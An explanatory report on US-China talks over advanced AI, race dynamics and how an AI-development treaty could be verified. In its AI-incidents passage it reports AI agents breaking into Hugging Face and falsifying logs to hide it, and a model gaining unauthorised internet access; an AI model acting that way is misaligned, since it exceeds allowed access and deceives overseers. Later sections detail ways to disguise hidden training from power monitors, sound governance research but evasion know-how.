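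Internal records could show when and why Xi decided to expand China's nuclear arsenal. Zhao places a likely milestone in that decision in 2016, before the worst deterioration in relations with Washington. If the records confirm this, American actions after 2016 can't have caused the original decision, though they may have accelerated the expansion. Historians would still need to find out whether Xi was preparing for an expected threat or seeking influence.

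The United States could have learned something about Russia by accepting Putin's offer. It could have watched Russian launchers from space during negotiations and left if Russia exceeded the limits. Better monitoring alone would probably not have saved New START, nor would knowing Russia's true aims, because the United States also wanted freedom to respond to China.

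## What stands in the way of limits on advanced AI?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about advanced AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has agreed to slow its development. The United States wants to keep its lead, and China is trying to catch up. Private companies build most of the leading systems, so a limit would have to bind them as well as the two governments.

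### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, though researchers usually keep that word for AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

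Some incidents that the two governments might report to each other have already happened. VOA reports that nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide the break-in. The agents ran on models made by the American company OpenAI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

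Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue is therefore mainly a remedy for misperception. If a Chinese agent accidentally shut down an American hospital, Washington might take it for an attack, and a quick explanation from Beijing could prevent retaliation. But a government that had attacked on purpose could give the same explanation, so Beijing would need to support its explanation with evidence.

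After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved. He added that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Even if both sides keep it, it restricts how their armed forces use AI but leaves them free to make AI more capable.

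United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November. On 2 December, the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was still unclear, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

### What have they refused?

Trump told the United Nations in September that he rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He also said he would not stifle something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution" (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). In Shenzhen he again opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Standard, *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*). Yet he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). He may have meant rules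 that each country sets for itself.

China is more open to international rules but has also rejected a slowdown. Xi wants the United Nations to take a leading role in regulating AI. But when the heads of American companies called for slower development in September, the Chinese foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". The Free Press Journal adds that he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

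The United States is meanwhile trying to limit China's AI without its consent. It restricts sales to China of the advanced chips that developers need in large numbers to train and run the best models. Chinese companies could get around this by renting computing power in other countries, so the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule in November to stop them (BIS, 2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. It also requires licences for certain advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November, the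 day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

These controls give Washington something to trade for a mutual limit, but they also give Beijing reason to think that any American proposal to slow down is another way of holding China back.

### Why would racing developers cut corners?

Two developers may both want safe AI and still make it dangerous by racing to build it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed how in *Racing to the Precipice*, which presents a mathematical model of teams competing to build a powerful AI first. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins.

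A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if the winner's AI is unsafe, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one is ahead in capability by Δ. If the leader chooses *s*, the other team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then get about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. Overtaking pays if

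*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above Δ/*e* without giving its rival a reason to overtake. If Δ is 0.2 and *e* is 1, the leader chooses 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If *e* is 0.5, the chance falls to 60 per cent. If *e* is 0.2, the leader can take every precaution.

The model's most surprising result is that knowing more about each other's progress can make the teams less safe. The table shows an example with two teams and *e* = 1, where each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

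| What each team knows | Safety level the winner chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability, not even its own | 1 | 0% |
| Its own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | Its lead over the other team, up to 1 | 42% |

Information is dangerous when it shows that the race is close. A team that knows nothing about the race gains too little from cutting safety to make it worthwhile, but one that knows it is weak has to cut safety to have much chance of winning. Teams cut safety most when both know they are almost level. If both know that the leader is ahead by 1 or more, the race is completely safe. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager have since studied how uncertainty and information affect the risks of technology races between states.

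This complicates the usual case for openness. A government that learned more about its rival's aims might become less hostile, which would lower *e* and make the race safer. If it learned instead that its rival was only a few weeks behind, it might cut corners on safety. Inspectors of AI laboratories would probably pass on the second kind of information unless they reported only on compliance.

The model also assumes that the first team to finish wins everything and that safety precautions always slow a team down, though real precautions may sometimes make a product more useful. The teams in the model cannot make agreements with each other.

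### Would a lead be decisive?

A limit on AI would be much harder to accept if the first state to build superintelligence could disarm everyone else, because a state that discovered a rival's cheating too late could never catch up. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen they would have no problems "as long as you and I are in charge". Even if both leaders were sincere, neither could promise how his successors would use a decisive lead.

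Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would stop any rival from gaining sole control of superintelligence by sabotaging its project, perhaps first with cyberattacks and eventually by bombing its data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. They call this deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

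In game 2, a lead is worth 5, mutual restraint 4 and a race 2. If sabotage has a probability *q* of turning an attempted lead back into a race, the attempt is worth 5 − 3*q* on average, which is less than restraint when *q* is above one-third. If a lead were decisive and worth 20, the attempt would be worth 20 − 18*q*, and *q* would have to be above about 89 per cent, so sabotage has to be more reliable to deter an attempt when a lead is worth more.

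It also depends on each side correctly judging what the other is doing. A data centre that trains a dangerous model may look much like one that runs a shopping service. If a government attacked the wrong one, its rival would see unprovoked aggression, but waiting to be sure might mean acting too late.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence might give a decisive military advantage, but argue that this makes racing self-defeating. A rival that expects to lose everything has a strong reason to start a war before the race ends. A government that rushes is also more likely to lose control of what it builds, and success would concentrate so much power that it could undermine democracy at home. They conclude that the superpowers face a problem of trust, as in game 1, not a prisoner's dilemma.

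Suppose winning the race is worth 20, but racing has some chance of ending in war or loss of control, worth −20. If that chance is 40 per cent, racing is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4, even to a state that is sure to be first. That is no better than mutual restraint. If the chance is 10 per cent, racing is worth 16. Two officials who agree completely about China's aims could still disagree about a limit because they estimate the chance of disaster differently.

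The argument therefore works only on governments that believe in the danger. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, seems to believe in it. According to VOA, he wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over AI a thousand times smarter than people. Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. If he is wrong, he has misjudged the technology, as European governments misjudged the strength of attack in 1914, and learning more about Xi would not correct that mistake.

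A lead in advanced AI may not be decisive. Rivals might copy new methods within months, or armies might take years to make good use of them. A limit would then be safer to accept, but also less necessary.

### Who would slow down if others did?

In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most capable models. He proposed independent safety evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among leading developers, and more international cooperation, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the heads of OpenAI and xAI, said they agreed.

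Some developers' statements suggest that they would slow down if the others did. But a company that planned to keep racing could say the same, since it would lose nothing by saying so and would gain if its competitors slowed down.

Actual pauses are better evidence. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said that pausing most training and evaluation of its most capable models in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage. It asked for common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind. But the pause followed an incident in which one of its models gained unauthorised access to the internet, so OpenAI had its own reasons to stop. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and that no security incident had prompted the decision.

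Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help improve later ones. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Amodei said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) dismisses the 14-day waiting period as hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. Even if dangerous self-improvement took six more generations of Anthropic's models, the waiting periods would add up to only 84 days.

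The small size of the offer fits the structural explanation, because a company that fears its competitors will give up only what it can safely lose. The offer is also a weak signal of sincerity, because a company that wanted only good publicity could give up two weeks too.

This does not show that American developers would accept equality with China. Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead and to tighten controls on exports of AI technology to China. His proposal might help solve the problem between Anthropic and OpenAI but leave the one between Washington and Beijing largely unchanged.

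The two governments have given even less sign that either would slow down if the other did. Trump and Gao Wen both defended fast development because of its benefits, and those benefits don't depend on what the other country does. If they meant it, neither government may want a limit at present, which would explain why they have not agreed on one. But either government may be hiding its interest in a limit as a bargaining tactic.

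American policy could change. Trump's party lost the midterm elections in November, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her statement gives Beijing some reason to doubt that Trump's refusal will last, although it doesn't show that most Democrats agree with her. Vaynman's work on the Cold War suggests that such doubts can sometimes help rivals reach an agreement.

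### Do the two governments misread each other?

Trump and the Chinese state-backed newspaper Global Times both attacked the September calls for a slowdown, but for opposite reasons. Trump said critics of AI were helping people who did not want it to succeed, and that this "could also be China". Global Times wrote that Amodei's true aim was to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly.

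They may have had different proposals in mind. If American companies slowed down alone, China would catch up. If both countries slowed down while the United States kept its chip controls, the American lead would probably last longer. China would object to that deal for the same reason the state with 60 bombers objected to a freeze that left its rival with 100. Amodei supports chip controls, so Global Times had some grounds for its suspicion. But that doesn't mean his concern about safety is a pretext, and his company has made at least a small sacrifice because of that concern.

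Chinese leaders are right to think the United States wants to stay ahead in AI, though they could misperceive how it would use its lead. Trump says the United States must beat China, and Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

American beliefs about China are harder to assess. According to Mint, the Chinese government presents AI as a tool for economic growth and global power, but Chinese officials also take the risks seriously in public. Beijing's internet regulator has warned that AI could escape human control, and even the Global Times editorial argued that shutting China out would make this more likely. An American who assumed that China saw no danger would be wrong.

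This evidence doesn't settle whether China is trying to build superintelligence to dominate other countries. The fear has some basis. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to help them make decisions faster than their enemies. But a state that wanted only to defend itself would want that too, so this doesn't prove hostile aims.

The two sides may also disagree about who is winning. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says China is close enough in AI to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. If Washington expects to win easily and Beijing expects to catch up, they may be unable to agree on terms, as may have happened in the talks on multiple warheads. More accurate information could help, but if it showed that the race was close, it could make both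 sides more reckless, as in the model of Armstrong and his co-authors.

While Trump and Xi hold their present views, the United States and China would probably not agree to limit advanced AI even if they understood each other's aims better. If Washington learned that China mainly wants growth and security, Trump would still object to slowing an industry he considers "almost completely good". Beijing would still face the chip controls even if it learned that American fears about safety are sincere. Better monitoring would be more useful for developers that would slow down if they could be sure others had done the same.

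An American offer to relax the chip controls in return for a joint limit would be better evidence of both sides' motives than their speeches. If China accepted, fear of permanent inferiority was probably an important part of its objection to a limit. If it refused, it might still expect to catch up without a deal, or it might value fast development more than any limit. Making the offer would also show that Washington was willing to give up part of the lead it says it needs.

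## Could limits on AI development be verified?

The United States and China could probably check a limit on the largest AI projects now, if each let the other's inspectors into its data centres. It would be much harder to rule out a small secret project, or to inspect a data centre without learning its owner's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, found that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, some with existing hardware alone and others only after major investment.

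### What could a treaty limit?

Developers create an advanced AI model by training it, which means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. This takes thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres. The same chips can then run the finished model for its users. A treaty could limit the chips, the training or the running of finished models.

| Possible limit | What an inspector could observe | Main difficulty |
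|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Factory output, sales records and the chips in each building | Owners already hold many chips that no inspector has counted |
| **Data centres** | Large buildings and their power supply | Small sites are hard to find |
| **Computation used in training** | Power use, traffic between chips and records of their work | The same chips can train models or run them |
| **Deployment** | Which models are running, and samples of their work | An approved model can do forbidden work, and the records contain users' private data |

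*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Several data centres can work together on one model, so a limit on the size of each would not be enough. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory.

### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform.

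| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would have banned it. The treaty would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ operations.

Within 120 days, governments would have to place every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an owner below the limit could not easily carry out banned training.

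The United States and China would lead the agreement through a council that approves surprise inspections and decides by consensus. Unless the final text made an exception, either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Baruch tried to avoid a similar problem in 1946 by proposing to remove the veto over punishments.

### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what the operator claims and rule out undeclared work, whether on known chips or in hidden buildings. The paper proposes six layers of checks.

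| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | The chip keeps a secure record of its work | A rival may not trust the manufacturer, and owners may have to replace older chips |
| **Network taps** | Devices copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| **Sensors outside the chips** | Sensors measure power use, and a trusted computer reruns some of the declared work | Both sides must trust that computer |
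| **Whistleblowers** | Staff report violations confidentially | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and compare their accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| **National intelligence** | Governments use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries may not be able to check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues consider the six layers largely independent. If each had a hypothetical 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, together they would have an 88 per cent chance. But several layers could fail at once. If a small, loyal team worked in a hidden building, its members would not talk and its chips would have no taps or sensors attached. Unless the chips reported their own location, only intelligence services could still expose the violation, and the chance would fall to 30 per cent.

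### What could inspectors do now?

Inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips, install cameras to check that none are removed, and interview staff. Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

Inspectors could check how a data centre uses its chips by adding up the hours each chip spends on known work. A site with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm what the chips did for 700,000 of them, 20,000 remain unexplained. At the speed the draft treaty assumes for H100s, that is enough for about 7 × 10²² operations. The site could not have broken the 10²⁴ ban that month, but it could have done training that needed approval.

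Another option is to let chips exchange data quickly within a small group but only slowly with the outside. A written answer to a user is a few kilobytes. Training across many groups may require them to exchange updates to all the model's weights, which is 200 gigabytes for 100 billion weights at two bytes each. Slow connections between groups would therefore allow a chatbot to work but make large-scale training impractical. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, although better training methods could reduce the amount of data the groups need to exchange.

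Some chips can already prove that they are genuine and show which program is running in a protected area, according to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist tampering by a powerful government, and they expect most of the methods they studied to need years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that nobody has built a prototype of an ambitious digital lock that would prevent training from starting until several parties approved it.

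### What did the tests of 2026 find?

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their software identified whether the chip was training a model, running one or doing other work, with 97 per cent accuracy. They then disguised the training in four ways. When they tested the software on a disguise it had not learned from, it caught at least 99 per cent of the training for three of the four. For the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 per cent, depending on the model. This rose to at least 98 per cent when they added a check for the brief dip in power as a model updates its weights. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

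Inspectors can't predict every way of disguising training, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of a chip doing only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. This method caught all 188 test episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours, a rate that would produce about 27,000 a day in a data centre with 10,000 chips. Inspectors might be able to ignore isolated alarms, because large-scale training would affect many chips at once, but Kimpson tested only one chip running a small model.

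Inspectors would also have to protect the first recording. Kimpson found that if the operator secretly trained a model during that recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without raising any false alarms on permitted work.

Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much computation a chip has done, because the energy used by each operation varies. Suppose an operator declares 60 operations, each of which could use between 1 and 1.5 units of energy. Inspectors have to accept any reading up to 90 units. If the operator keeps every operation to 1 unit, it can run 30 hidden operations on top of the declared 60 without exceeding that limit.

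*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this effect on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of a chip's normal capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster, less precise number format. When inspectors could rerun the declared work and restrict how the chip operated, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 per cent.

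Even that may be too much for a strict treaty. About 3,200 H100s running at full capacity perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. If the same percentage applied to them, their owner could hide nearly six times as much training as the draft treaty allows.

### What could inspections expose?

A model's weights are a file that a spy could copy, so a single theft could give a rival the result of a very expensive training run. Inspectors might also learn about training methods, users' data, and military or intelligence work. The draft treaty would require developers to show inspectors all the code and data for any training above 10²² operations, but inspectors could not take copies away.

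Governments would also have to declare where their chips are. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips together, because they are then easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable. But a government that feared sabotage could see the declared locations as a list of targets, as Moscow might have seen the photographs from Open Skies.

The treaty would allow less physical access at military and intelligence sites and more automated checks. This would protect secrets but also make those sites attractive places to cheat.

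*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper by Cankaya, proposes a way to keep confidential data inside the inspected building. Network taps would turn each record of the chips' work into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record but doesn't reveal its contents. Inspectors would receive the hashes, and the operator would keep the records. Later, inspectors would choose some records at random, and the operator would put them into an isolated computer. The computer would check them against the hashes, rerun the work and report only what both sides had agreed to disclose, such as whether the model was on an approved list.

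Random checks are more likely to catch large violations than small ones. If inspectors check one record in a thousand, a violation that leaves 5,000 suspicious records has less than a 1 per cent chance of going undetected, but one that leaves 100 has about a 90 per cent chance.

Each side would check the results with its own hardware, so neither would have to trust the other's chips. This matters because, according to Cankaya in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole data centre and the outside world, which would also avoid shared chips.

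These systems are still designs, and Cankaya asks other specialists to look for flaws in his. Lawfare describes a demonstration of a related idea, in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic all inspected the same program and then ran it on private data without revealing the data to each other. But they were cooperating, whereas rival governments might try to steal the data.

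Honest errors could also reopen the dispute over secrecy. Cankaya expects the system to check millions of pieces of work a day, so even an error rate of one in a million would produce false alarms every day. A mismatch could come from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray, and inspectors might need to see more of the confidential data to find the cause. If inspectors treated every mismatch as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse.

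### Is AI too widely used to inspect?

Vaynman and Volpe expect both of their variables to make limits on AI hard to verify. Inspectors would have to examine how an AI system works to tell whether it is military or civilian, and this access could expose other secrets because so many weapons and businesses will use AI. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how governments use AI instead of what AI they have. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed to such a limit in Shenzhen in November 2026, saying that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The drawback of limiting use is that other governments can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

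Their argument is weaker against a limit on training. If a treaty bans all training above a certain size, inspectors can treat military and civilian models alike. They still have to distinguish large-scale training from other work, but the 2026 tests suggest that this may be possible.

Far fewer companies make AI chips than use them. Scher and colleagues say that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the advanced processors in AI chips, and that only ASML makes a machine essential to producing them. Inspectors could count chips at the factory without learning what any army does with them, much as nuclear inspectors concentrate on the plants that make bomb material. They would also need access to factories in China, where the chip industry is growing. To check how chips are used, inspectors would still have to enter data centres, where the risk of exposing secrets is high.

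Limits on deployment fit Vaynman and Volpe's prediction better. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. Their treaty concentrates on training partly because the models of August 2025 seemed unable to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assessment may already be out of date, since Anthropic now plans to use its new models to help improve later ones.

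### How does a fixed threshold erode?

Better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a model that takes *C* operations to train today will take *C*/*gᵗ* after *t* years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that *g* has been about 3. The table shows how many operations a model that takes 10²⁵ today would need in later years if *g* is 3, with *g* = 6 for comparison.

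| Years from now | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²¹ |

The draft treaty would ban this training today. At the sixfold rate, a developer could do it with the inspectors' approval after two years and without approval after four. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of progress at the usual rate.

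The treaty's technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it. With lower thresholds, inspectors would have to check smaller groups of chips. To keep up with a threefold improvement each year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after the first year and two after the second. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers.

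Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes training more efficient. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Inspectors could also look for unapproved methods in the training that the treaty allows. But a new idea is easier to hide than a data centre, and the ban could also stop useful research. Even if the ban only partly worked, training efficiency would improve more slowly than it has while companies were free to compete.

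### Would inspectors find cheating in time?

A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000. At the speed they assume, 1,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. A battleship took two years or more to build, so a rival had much longer to notice it and respond.

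One breach of the 10²⁴ limit might do little harm, since Scher and colleagues set it below the level they expect to be dangerous with 2025 methods. But nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take, and the amount falls as methods improve. Suppose it would take 10²⁶ operations today. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need just over three years, which might give intelligence services time to find it. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the same site would need only about 130 days after two years. If they became six times as efficient each year, it would need about 32. A six-month search would be fast enough today but too slow after two years of improvement at either rate.

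If a model trained in violation of a limit gave its owner a lasting advantage, other governments could not deter the violation by threatening to resume the race once they discovered it. They would have to find the training site while training was still under way and agree on a response in time.

A government could also leave the treaty openly. The draft lets countries keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI. A country that left could therefore soon resume large-scale training. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries gave up their chips and the means of making them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. That would give other countries far more time to respond, but people would lose the AI services that run on those chips.
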